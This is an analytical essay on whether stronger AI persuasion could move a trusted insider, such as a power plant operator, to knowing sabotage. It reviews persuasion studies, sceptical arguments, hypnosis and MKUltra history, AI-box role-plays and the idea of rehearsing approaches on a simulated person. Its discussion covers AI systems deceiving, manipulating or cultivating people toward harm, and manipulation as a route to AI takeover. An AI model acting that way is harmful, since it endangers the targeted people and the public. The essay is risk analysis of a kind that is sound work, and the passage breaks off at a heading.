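# Whether stronger AI persuasion could turn trust into sabotage

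## What lies between trusting someone and committing sabotage for them

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, want or do through communication. Researchers have studied it mainly in politics and charitable giving, where the systems already do well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved people's opinions further than elite competitive debaters did. A harder question is whether persuasion could lead someone to commit sabotage, which means deliberately damaging or disabling equipment, systems or an institution's work. Suppose a power plant operator has talked for months with a friend they know only online and has come to trust them. The friend, who may be a person or an AI system, wants the plant damaged. What would it take, beyond trust, for the operator to do it?

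Security staff would call the operator an insider. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The insiders who matter here are those whose jobs give them legitimate access to the thing an attacker wants damaged. CISA defines sabotage broadly, to include skipping maintenance procedures, contaminating a clean space and deleting code.

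CISA counts harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". The harm is unwitting if the friend lies about what a command does and the operator types it in believing it to be harmless. The friend then gets a damaged plant without anyone having agreed to damage it. Phishing emails already work this way, and CISA lists opening an infected attachment in one among the accidents by which insiders do harm. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's updated guide to insider threats adds material on artificial intelligence. Knowing sabotage requires the operator to understand that the act is harmful. They can be wrong about the friend's name, country and motives, and even about whether the friend is human, and still know that the pump will break. In an intermediate case, the operator knows that the pump will break but believes a false story about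 why it must. That still counts as knowing sabotage, although deception did much to persuade the operator.

### Persuasion, manipulation, payment and coercion

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive language models, defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and decisions, and that the person could in principle resist. This broad sense of persuasion, common in the AI literature, includes manipulation. Manipulation deceives people or exploits their weaknesses, whereas rational persuasion gives them reasons they can inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a man who has run out of good reasons and resorts to charm, guilt and exaggeration.

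The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people disagree about where manipulation starts. One reason, according to Jones and Bergen, is that a set of true but carefully selected facts doesn't clearly fall on either side of the line. The distinction matters less than it might seem in the operator's case, because a friend who wants a plant damaged will use whatever works. It matters mostly as a warning against considering only honest debate, since a persuader limited to that would have a much harder job.

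The distinction between persuasion and payment or coercion matters more. Payment offers something in exchange for the act, and coercion threatens the person if they refuse. An AI system that could wire the operator a million dollars or publish their medical records might well get its way, but it would do so through money or threats rather than communication. Arguments about superhuman persuasion, meaning persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the most persuasive humans, often go wrong because the people who find the idea obvious are including bribery and blackmail, while those who find it absurd are thinking only of talk.

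The sceptical essay *Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that much human persuasion is a trade, in which people give others what they want and get something back, and that intelligence alone can't supply money or social status. A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* adds that bribery doesn't scale, because everyone's money is limited. Both points are fair, though an AI system working for a government or a criminal group could spend its employer's money. Payment also complicates real cases of remote recruitment. If a recruit liked the handler and also took the handler's cash, the case is poor evidence of what the liking could have done by itself.

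### Five steps and their product

The path from a first message to a damaged plant has five steps:

1. **Contact (C).** The operator keeps talking to the friend for weeks or months. Building a relationship over distance in order to make a request later is remote cultivation.
2. **Trust (T).** The operator comes to trust the friend.
3. **Harmless request (R).** The friend asks for something innocent and the operator does it.
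4. **Harmful request (H).** The friend asks for something that the operator knows to be harmful, and the operator agrees.
5. **Act (A).** The operator carries it out without telling anyone.

The chance that one approach ends in knowing sabotage by this route is the product of the chance of each step, given that all the earlier steps have happened:

P(sabotage) = P(C) × P(T | C) × P(R | C, T) × P(H | C, T, R) × P(A | C, T, R, H)

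The bar means "given". The formula is the ordinary rule for the chance that several things all happen, and it doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

There is decent reason to think AI systems can manage the early steps with some people. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reports that users of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first built at Microsoft, averaged 23 conversational turns per session in the developers' own study, against nine for texting between humans. It also cites interviews in which users of another companion, Replika, were fairly quick to share intimate details, and warns that such trust could later be used to persuade them. People can also come to trust an AI because it is useful. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician who believes an AI adviser's false accusation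 against a human aide because the adviser has so often been right. The essay claims that most people could be led into something "slightly crazy", but not into believing that 1+1=3.

The value of progress on the early steps depends on the fourth step. The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and only their proportions matter.

| Scenario | Contact | Trust | Harmless request | Harmful request | Act | Total |
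|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Trust doubled | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| First three steps certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Harmful request raised to 1 in 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 in 2,000 |

Doubling the rate of trust only doubles the overall rate of sabotage. Even a persuader who wins over everyone they contact and gets every small favour would get sabotage from only one person in 5,000, because the fourth step still succeeds only one time in a thousand. Raising the fourth step's rate to one in twenty would increase the overall rate more than perfecting the first three steps together.

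The table changes one column while keeping the others fixed, but in practice they may change together. If a more skilful friend wins the trust of twice as many operators, the additional operators are probably warier, so the average chance at the fourth step could fall. But whatever deepens trust might also make operators more willing to grant a harmful request, in which case the total would rise much faster than trust. Most of the disagreement about AI and sabotage is about how greater trust affects this willingness, which can't be determined from the table.

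### How sabotage differs from sending money

Some people send money to a person they know only through a screen. Knowingly committing sabotage for that person differs in more than scale, partly because it harms others. People who send their savings to a false friend bear the loss themselves, and they usually don't know it is a loss because they expect repayment or a life together. That puts them closer to an operator who types in a command without knowing what it does. A knowing saboteur at a power plant sees beforehand that the damage will fall on colleagues and customers.

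The legal risk is of another order too. Sending one's own savings to a friend is ordinarily no crime. Section 1366 in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for knowingly and willfully damaging an energy facility, if the damage exceeds $100,000 or significantly interrupts the facility's work. If someone dies, the maximum is life. The 20-year provision reaches attempts and conspiracies, so an operator could face prosecution before anything had broken. (The section leaves out nuclear sites and interstate gas pipelines.)

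An operator's professional identity is another barrier. Their job is to keep the plant running safely, and most will have spent years doing it. Sabotage would betray that work in a way that sending someone money would not. But the barrier is lower for some operators. According to CISA, many malicious insiders want to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus, or a dismissal. For an operator like that, the probability of the fourth step may be well above one in a thousand even before they meet an online friend.

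The last difference is the presence of colleagues, which matters mostly at the fifth step. Someone can make a bank transfer alone at home in a few minutes, while a plant has other people on shift who may notice something odd. HSToday's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Organizations to Take Action Against Insider Threats* quotes a CISA official, Steve Casapulla, who calls people "the first and best line of defense" and wants employees to feel able to report concerns. This is a statement of policy and doesn't include data on how often colleagues catch anyone.

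Scams and sabotage can both start small, so this supposed difference between them looks weaker than the others. A scammer can ask for a little money first and then build up to larger amounts. Similarly, a person can skip maintenance checks one at a time, and a skipped check counts as sabotage in CISA's sense.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers randomly assign people either to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group that gets something else, and then compare the two groups. Without the control group, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of that week's news or of answering the same question twice.

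In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had them talk by text for a median of 14 minutes, and asked again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject. The attitude effect is the change in stated opinion that the conversation caused, measured as the difference from the control group's average rating afterwards. The debaters' effect was 8.3 percentage points, and AI's was 4.6 points larger.

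A percentage point (pp) is the difference between two percentages. A rise from 10% to 15% is 5 pp, even though it is also a 50% increase. The unit means different things in different experiments. For opinions, 1 pp is one point on the 0–100 scale. For petitions, it is one more signer per hundred people. When the same team measured gifts to charity out of a £1 bonus, 1 pp was an extra penny per person on average. So a 12 pp effect on opinions is not meaningfully the same size as a 12 pp effect on signatures.

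Signatures and gifts are behavioural effects, meaning changes in what people do compared with a control group. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions and counted only those who completed the process with a name and an email address. Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, effects on support for the petition barely correlated with effects on signing (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). So a measured change of opinion is a poor guide to compliance, which means doing what another person asks whether or not one's opinions have changed. A persuader may not need to convince the operator that damaging the plant is right, and an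 operator who has become more sympathetic to the friend's politics may still be far from acting on them.

The measured effect also depends on the control group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, gave its control group cards that already argued for one side. Its results therefore measure what an AI conversation adds to one-sided reading, a tougher comparison than a chat about something unrelated. When the debater study's participants rated the same policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. That was after a single conversation, though, and remote cultivation involves hundreds.

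None of these designs tests the fourth step. The petition study describes the actions it measured as relatively undemanding, and Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, which is partly why they used invented charities, funds and supplements. Rare sabotage would also be hard to measure. If the true rate doubled from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, an experiment with 5,000 people in each group would expect about five saboteurs in one group and ten in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Evidence on harmful requests has to come from stand-ins, such as obedience research and romance-scam experiments, and from the records of real recruits and scam victims.

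There are three views on how a much more persuasive AI would affect the operator's choice. Sceptics hold that conversation alone could not get an unwilling person to commit sabotage knowingly, however intelligent the persuader. Others think that an AI system with a sufficiently accurate model of a particular person could search for whatever would move that person, possibly to extreme acts. The third view is that persuasion only slightly better than the best humans manage would be enough, because an AI system could approach many people and would need only a few to agree.

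## The case that no persuader could obtain sabotage from an unwilling person

The economist Bryan Caplan put the sceptical view bluntly on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He said that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find "10 words that will make me kill myself". His host, Rob Wiblin, agreed, though he worries about AI far more than Caplan does.

A speaker limited to ten words can't hear an answer, learn from it and try again. The power plant operator's online friend can do so for months, because the operator writes back. At 500 words a day, the friend would send about 90,000 words, roughly the length of a novel, in half a year.

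The sceptical essay that described much human persuasion as a trade makes a more careful version of Caplan's argument. On this view, an AI could persuade someone in five minutes that 2+2=4, but not that they should kill their grandmother. Intelligence can't always make up for limited means. A chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. A persuader who can use only text, and knows only what the other person has typed, is at a similar disadvantage.

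A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different strings of ten words. The persuader can still fail, either because none of those strings would work on this person or because one would but the persuader can't tell which. More intelligence helps only with the second problem. A longer conversation helps with both, because each reply reveals something about the person, and because months of talk can change what the person cares about, so that they might consider a request that would once have ended the friendship.

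Caplan also argues that even if an AI made the ideas for a weapon free, the builders would still need a laboratory and materials, since one input rarely substitutes for another. This is less reassuring about insiders, because the operator already has the access, training and tools, and lacks only the willingness, which is what a persuader tries to change.

### A ladder of persuasive power

The same sceptical essay ranks persuaders by what they could achieve:

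| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Convince people of some things, but less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match someone close to you who really wants something, or the best car salesman in town |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and give people new goals to devote their lives to |
| 4a. Charismatic leader, multiplied | Do the same to a great many people at once, with a different approach for each |
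| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of |

The author thinks AI has already reached level 1, would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible, and would be very surprised by level 5.

The case against level 5 is mostly about how hard it would be to control a brain. If a person can perform an action, some state of their brain would lead to it, but a controller would have to work out what that state is and then produce it using only words or sounds. Scientists have set off seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to make the neurons sensitive to light and then shine light on the exposed brain. A seizure is also uncoordinated, whereas crossing a control room to open the right valve takes a long series of coordinated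 movements. Brains may be as hard to forecast as the weather, or may take too much computation to simulate. Two people who behave alike may also have brains that work differently, just as two computers can show the same picture while one runs Linux and the other Windows.

Human brains might still have weak points similar to those of AI models. Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can construct innocent-looking inputs that force a particular output. But nobody has a person's weights, so a persuader couldn't construct such inputs for a person in the same way.

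The essay argues against level 4b by comparing persuasion to selling cars. Selling a car to somebody who wants one takes ordinary skill, but selling one to somebody who doesn't is close to impossible. A persuader who is good at the easy task may therefore still be far from able to do the hard one.

Sabotage doesn't require either of these levels. The essay's examples of level 3 include Hitler, whose followers did much worse things than breaking a pump. A sceptic can therefore draw the line at 4a and still expect a very persuasive AI to get somebody to commit sabotage. The line only rules out getting it from anyone the persuader chooses.

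If committing sabotage proves that a person was willing all along, no evidence could count against the sceptics. A fairer test of unwillingness is whether, before meeting the friend, the operator had no wish to damage the plant and would have refused to do it.

The author also doubts that AI can match human persuaders, because people know they are dealing with a machine. Early cinema audiences crouched in their seats when a train came towards them, but audiences never started running for the exits as films became far more realistic, because they know they are in a cinema. The author adds that prisons work even though prisoners have every reason to talk their way out. The cinema comparison fails if the operator believes the friend is human, which is much easier to arrange in text than in person. The prison argument is stronger because it concerns real staff under real pressure, though some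 prison staff do help inmates escape.

### Acting against one's own interest

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", which experiments could in principle test.

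Their reason is that trained humans are already close to the limit in both tasks, and that most of the remaining error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. They think AI dominates chess because speed is an advantage in chess. Other sceptics argue that persuasion may have a fairly low skill ceiling, since human reactions are noisy and people push back. They compare it to noughts and crosses, which nobody can play much better than a competent adult.

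*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that people can't tell where a limit lies while their own performance is still below it. Human accuracy at predicting the structure of proteins stuck at around 40%, for reasons other than speed, until AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached about 90%. This is a good example against the general claim about limits, but a less good guide to persuasion, because a person, unlike a protein, can become suspicious and stop answering.

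According to the reply, evidence is also already falsifying the prediction about persuasion. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information, beat human opponents in most one-on-one debates, and deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. The debates were about opinions, so they don't test a prediction about acting against one's interest. The deaths do involve self-interest, but there is no comparison with a trained human, and it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

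Experiments in 2026 came closer. AI beat elite debaters at changing opinions, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that chatbots outdid experienced campaigners at getting people to give money. The AI competed against trained humans, but the acts cost people little. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised this problem about an older evaluation, in which participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often donate of their own accord, so a donation is poor evidence that anyone acted against their interest. The £1 bonuses in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are an even weaker test.

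So the prediction survives, but the reasoning behind it is somewhat weaker. If trained humans were near the limit of persuasion in general, AI should not have beaten them at changing opinions either. Narayanan and Kapoor would now need a reason why the limit is lower for acts where people have more to lose. There may well be one, since people think harder about such acts.

The two authors admit that the prediction needs tightening, and they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. In remote cultivation, patience could be most of an AI's advantage. An AI that answers at three in the morning, every night for a year, could get someone to break the pump without being a better persuader in any deep sense.

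The prediction also wouldn't make the plant safe even if it were true. It compares AI with trained humans, and some trained humans, such as fraudsters, are good at getting people to act against their interests. It also doesn't cover an operator who has come to believe sabotage is in their interest, perhaps because they want revenge on their employer.

### Why people may be hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS, has a theory of why persuasion should have limited power. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that communication lasts only if it benefits both sides on average. If listening had mostly harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, just as cave animals lost their sight. Chimpanzees, who have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a human who tries to help them by pointing. Humans could become much more open than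 chimpanzees because they also became good at checking what others told them, a combination Mercier calls "open vigilance".

People first check whether a claim is plausible by comparing it with what they already believe, so they balk if someone mentions an elephant in the back garden. They can still accept a claim that fails this check if it comes with a good argument or from a source they trust. That trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has a reason to tell it. Mercier says he wouldn't believe even his own brother in a game of poker, because the two of them want opposite things. He also says that people who are tired or distracted mostly stop changing their minds, rather than becoming easier to convince.

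This suggests a better argument about the harmful request than Caplan's. Suppose the friend has spent six months earning the operator's trust and then asks the operator to break the pump. The request shows that the friend wants something that would ruin the operator, so a vigilant person should trust the friend less at that moment. If so, trust can't build up until it is large enough for any purpose, because a harmful request reduces the trust it relies on.

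The evolutionary argument for this claim applies to averages. Listening can benefit people in general even if a few listeners lose everything, and someone seeking a saboteur needs only one of those few. The argument also concerns harm rather than falsehood, so it allows for many false beliefs that don't harm the believer. In the interview, Wiblin objected that our ancestors dealt mostly with people they knew, whereas strangers with research budgets now try to influence us all day. Mercier agreed that the environment has changed, but thinks people today more often err by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

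Vigilance is also weaker against someone with a long record of being right. In the hypothetical case in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the politician had earlier ignored the AI adviser's doubts about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up paying $40 million for emergency repairs. After a few episodes like that, a properly vigilant person would defer to the adviser. But such a record is mostly evidence of the adviser's competence, and weaker evidence of its loyalty, which a request for sabotage would call into question.

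Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, such as the belief that there is a desk in front of you, which guide behaviour, from reflective beliefs, which people can hold just as confidently but hardly act on. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents keeps quiet out of fear, while someone who believes that an all-powerful CIA staged the 9/11 attacks tells everyone without fear. This distinction helps the sceptics, because the opinions that AI shifts in experiments may be largely reflective and so unlikely to lead to sabotage.

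But Mercier's account of groups supports the other side. He reports that religious converts tend to join for the company and the activities, and pick up the doctrine afterwards. New recruits to radical movements say appalling things, he suggests, partly to alienate everyone else and so prove their loyalty. These people made sacrifices because they wanted to belong, and need not have been persuaded by any argument. A lonely operator's closest friend may be able to influence the operator in the same way, without overcoming their vigilance.

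Mercier worries even less about AI than about human persuaders, though he is thinking mainly of mass misinformation. In a passage reprinted in Wiblin and Rodriguez's *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (2025), he argues that the bottleneck is attention, since the internet already holds far more articles than anyone will read. He adds that he doesn't know much about language models. He expects any gain from AI to come from tailoring arguments to the individual, and assumes that the philosopher Peter Singer would convince far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them. Simon likewise thinks it is easy to be persuasive but hard to get attention. That is a sound objection to fears about propaganda, but in the operator's case it applies only to first contact, because the friend has had the operator's attention for months by the time of the harmful request.

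### Famous persuaders and their circumstances

Perhaps even the humans on level 3 were not as persuasive as they look. The essay with the ladder suggests that Hitler, Steve Jobs and Rasputin all owed much to their situations. It paraphrases Carl Jung's view that Hitler voiced what a large part of the public already wanted. If so, somebody else might have filled the role. Jobs had a reputation for bending people's sense of reality, but the effect didn't reach much beyond selling computers and phones. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian imperial couple because they believed he could heal their son, and because the Tsarina was foreign-born and isolated.

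Other sceptics add that famous politicians tend to rise once, in one setting, and that nobody has shown they could do it again elsewhere. Similarly, beyond a modest level of skill, a salesperson's success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Possible exceptions include Lyndon Johnson, whose handling of other politicians looks like an unusual personal talent.

This account of history is probably right, and it does count against the idea of a persuader who can move anyone, but it is less reassuring about sabotage. If a persuader's success depends mostly on circumstances, one who can find the right circumstances needs less talent. Rasputin happened upon a frightened and isolated couple, whereas someone who wants a plant damaged can look for a frightened and isolated operator and doesn't need a whole nation to be receptive.

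Rasputin's career ended when other people saw what was going on and murdered him. An operator's colleagues can intervene without violence, but they have less evidence to act on, because they have never met the friend and may not know the friend exists.

### Hypnosis and the CIA

In *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment* (1965), Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked participants to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of fuming acid with their bare hands, and throw the acid at an assistant. Hidden precautions kept everyone safe. Five of the six deeply hypnotised participants complied, as did all six who were told to fake hypnosis and many who were neither hypnotised nor pretending. Participants said afterwards that they had assumed the experimenters wouldn't let anyone get hurt.

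Sceptics often cite hypnosis as a supposedly extraordinary power that turned out to be ordinary, and the study supports them on that point. But almost nobody refused, so it doesn't show that people under hypnosis will refuse to do harm. Hypnosis could not have raised the compliance rate above that of the participants who were faking it, because all six of them complied. The participants also believed that the acts were safe, so the study provides little evidence of what they would have done if they had believed otherwise.

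The psychologist John Watkins thought that hypnosis could produce real violence. In 1947 he described a hypnotised soldier who attacked an officer after Watkins suggested that the officer was an enemy about to kill him. Even if the report is accurate, the soldier was deceived into believing he was defending himself, so the case is not evidence that hypnosis can make someone knowingly commit sabotage.

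Fear that Chinese and Korean captors had learned to "brainwash" prisoners during the Korean War helped to drive the CIA's research on controlling behaviour, in programmes called Bluebird, Artichoke and, from 1953, MKUltra. Mercier concludes that the captors starved and beat their prisoners and converted practically nobody. Twenty-one of several thousand American prisoners refused to go home after the war, for reasons that historians still dispute. The captors failed at mass conversion, but a rate of even one in 200 would be enough for someone looking for a single insider.

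The CIA's programmes tested drugs, hypnosis and other methods, often on people who had not agreed to take part. John Marks pieced together much of the story from released files in *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979). He describes a 1954 test in which Morse Allen, an official on the Artichoke programme, hypnotised a secretary, who then aimed an unloaded pistol at a sleeping colleague and pulled the trigger. Allen gave the result little weight, because the secretary was a volunteer obeying a legitimate superior and may have sensed that nothing terrible would happen. Orne and Evans's study is hard to interpret for the same reason.

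As far as anyone can tell from the surviving files, the CIA never found a dependable way to make someone act against their will, though it destroyed most of the MKUltra records in 1973. That is fairly good evidence against levels 4b and 5, or at least against any version that a determined human organisation could find. The CIA had money, about two decades and very few scruples, so if a simple trick existed for overriding a person's will, the agency had a decent chance of finding it.

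MKUltra's failure is much weaker evidence about what a patient and highly intelligent friend could do. The CIA's researchers wanted a quick method that would work on uncooperative people, and they relied heavily on chemicals. They didn't test what a year of well-judged conversation could do. Meanwhile, the agency's ordinary officers were persuading foreign officials to knowingly betray their governments at great risk, usually with some mixture of money, grievance and belief. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKUltra, eventually concluded that its techniques affected individuals too unpredictably to be useful in operations. A persuader that could predict well how a particular person would respond would not have that problem.

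## The case that a superhuman model of one person could obtain extreme acts

Some people who worry about AI think a sufficiently intelligent system could achieve far more with words than anyone ever has. It would build a model of one person, using what they have written, said and done to predict how they would react to things nobody has said to them yet. If that model were much better than a close friend's understanding, the AI could look for whatever would lead a power plant operator to damage the plant.

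In 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a mind faster and better than a human's could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom meant these powers to be relative to other agents. An AI could therefore have the superpower of manipulation and still be unable to manipulate some people. An AI that was good at AI research might also gain this superpower by building its own social skills.

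At least four separate arguments support the idea, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

### Extreme acts already happen

The simplest argument begins with the fact that people do extreme things, sometimes because somebody talked them into it. Its steps are:

1. Some people have knowingly committed sabotage or worse.
2. What they did followed from what they were like and what had happened to them.
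3. For those people, therefore, some sequence of experiences led to the act.
4. A good enough model of the operator could find a sequence that would lead the operator there too.
5. The friend could supply that sequence in messages.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a recent post, argues from figures such as Lenin and Hitler that "if he could do it so can an ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Its author concedes that luck helped both men but notes that they wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), by Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes a similar argument and credits many of its ideas to Carl Shulman. Barnes reasons that it must be possible to persuade someone at least as well as the most charismatic humans could, given plenty of time with that person and plenty of information about them.

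Extending the argument from those people to this operator assumes that everybody has some route to sabotage. We know that a man who blew up a railway line had one, but it doesn't follow that everybody does. Perhaps nearly everyone does. Many operators would gladly wreck a plant that powered an occupying army's barracks if that army had killed their family. But a friend on a screen can't bring about an occupation. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* acknowledges that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and argues that an AI could wait for a chance too. Waiting works better for an AI seeking political power than for a friend who wants this operator to break this pump.

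A model could obtain more through text if it lied. It might convince the operator that an atrocity had happened when it hadn't, and the operator might damage the plant because of it, still knowing that this was sabotage. But the operator could usually check a story terrible enough to justify that.

Even if some set of messages would work, the friend has to find it, and how hard that is depends on feedback. A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. The operator's replies give similar feedback about trust, because they show whether the friendship is growing. But they may not show how close the operator is to agreeing to sabotage, because most operators have never considered it and the friend can't ask without revealing the plan.

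Barnes offers some medical evidence that brains can hold almost any belief. After certain brain injuries, people become convinced that they don't exist, or that impostors have replaced their family. She adds that producing a chosen belief seems much harder than producing one of these natural delusions. She suspects that beliefs about whom to trust may be among the easier ones to produce, and that this may partly explain cults. If she is right, it could be easy to create trust but still hard to create a willingness to do harm.

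The sequence also has to go unnoticed until it is complete. A two-year plan fails if the operator's sister sees the messages after six months. In the debate that prompted *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the author's opponent said that society, unlike a computer, notices strange events and pushes back. That objection is stronger against an AI taking over a country than against a private friendship, which hardly anyone can see.

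Supporters reply that people are bad at judging which attacks are impossible. Security researchers have recovered a secret key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers that shared a USB hub with it. Few people would have guessed that this could work, and supporters think a human brain is far less secure than a phone. But the attack needed the phone to keep using the key for about an hour. The operator can't make the same decision thousands of times from the same starting point, because they remember the last attempt. The comparison is a fair warning against ruling out an attack on a brain just because no one can imagine it, but it doesn't show that such an attack exists.

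### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002, Yudkowsky played two games to test people's claims that they could always refuse to let an AI out. He played an AI in a sealed computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who could let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours, and he had promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 in one game and $20 in the other for refusing. Both gatekeepers let him out. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he reports winning one and losing two of three more games, played after people had begun to offer thousands of dollars as stakes.

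Other people have played since. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* explains that the AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and that the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly, so tricking the gatekeeper into it doesn't count. It is unusual for a test of persuasion to exclude all three methods.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't think of an argument that would move them have merely done "a search that hasn't yet turned up a path". The games support this, since some gatekeepers were wrong about what they would do. But nobody outside the games knows why, because the rules forbid players from revealing what happened, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

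The main objection is that the players knew it was a game. *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that the gatekeepers could see that they were talking to Yudkowsky and weren't guarding a dangerous machine. Opening the box in the first two games cost them a few dollars and hurt nobody. The participants who threw acid for Orne and Evans had similar reasons to think that no harm would follow. The rules also made the gatekeeper keep talking and forbade consulting real friends, whereas the operator can close the laptop or call someone. But Yudkowsky was only human and had a few hours, so the games can't show how much a better persuader with more time could do.

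In 2025 a man ran a looser public test on a prediction market, where traders bet on whether they could persuade him to settle the market as "yes". He had promised to try hard to settle it as "no", and said afterwards that he would have given himself an 80% chance of doing so. He gave in after a month, another sign that people overestimate their own resistance. But by then traders had pledged roughly $4,000 to charity, so the test provides little evidence about persuasion without payment. He also noticed that when one side tried harder to persuade him, so did the other. That opposition would be missing if an operator kept an online friend secret.

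### Rehearsing on a simulation

If an AI could simulate the operator, it could try thousands of approaches on the simulation and use only the best one on the real person. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says this would turn persuasion into an optimisation problem. The argument holds only if the simulation is accurate enough to rank the approaches and uses little enough compute to run many times, and if at least one of the approaches works.

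Humans never evolved the ability to rehearse a conversation a thousand times on a copy of the listener, so human performance is weak evidence of what such rehearsal could achieve. This is probably the best answer to the idea that humans are already near the limit of persuasion.

Early versions of the argument were more modest. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that some ways of persuading people need more refinement than any human has the data or time for, but that an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people. He expected gradual progress and doubted that the improvement would be massive. He also imagined an input that could make a mind switch sides in a conflict, but thought it would presumably work only on AIs, because an attacker could steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it. *Artificial Influence* makes a smaller claim, that an AI can write many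 possible replies and send whichever seems most persuasive, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. Choosing the next message is much easier than predicting the outcome of a year-long friendship.

The sceptics' doubts about simulating a brain matter less here, because the simulation needn't model individual neurons. People who have been married for thirty years can often predict what their spouse will say without knowing any neuroscience. The more serious difficulty is that they predict each other best in familiar situations. The operator's messages may record thousands of reactions to jokes, complaints and small favours, but none to a request for sabotage from someone they love.

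More data on people's opinions after conversations wouldn't fill that gap. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, each followed by a question about the person's opinions. She warns that what people say just after a conversation may not be what they believe, and that lasting changes in what they do are harder to measure. Data on sabotage would be even harder to get, because the only direct way to collect it would be to ask people to commit sabotage.

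False positives matter more when success is rare. Suppose the friend tests 1,000 approaches on the simulation and exactly one would work on the real operator. If the simulation correctly predicts success for that one but also predicts it for 1% of the others, about ten bad approaches pass as well. The friend then has about a one in eleven chance of picking the right one, roughly 90 times better than choosing blindly, so even a flawed simulation could help a lot. But any of the other ten could end the friendship or prompt the operator to go to the police, and if none of the 1,000 approaches would work, about ten would still pass. The actual gain depends on how accurately anyone can predict one person's choices, which researchers have begun to measure.

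The simulation would also have to include how the operator sees the friend. Another commenter on the same post points out that the same words have a different effect coming from a frightening man than from a child. The cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as argument. Daryl Davis, a Black musician, befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan and got some of them to leave. The commenter suggests this was partly because knowing him clashed with what they believed. A program that tested only arguments would miss most of these influences.

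The model may also not need to be of one person. *Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that sorting people into about 100 types would probably capture most of the benefit of modelling them individually. If so, an AI could do nearly as well with much less information about the operator, but the extra precision of a superhuman model would add little.

### Wants that conflict

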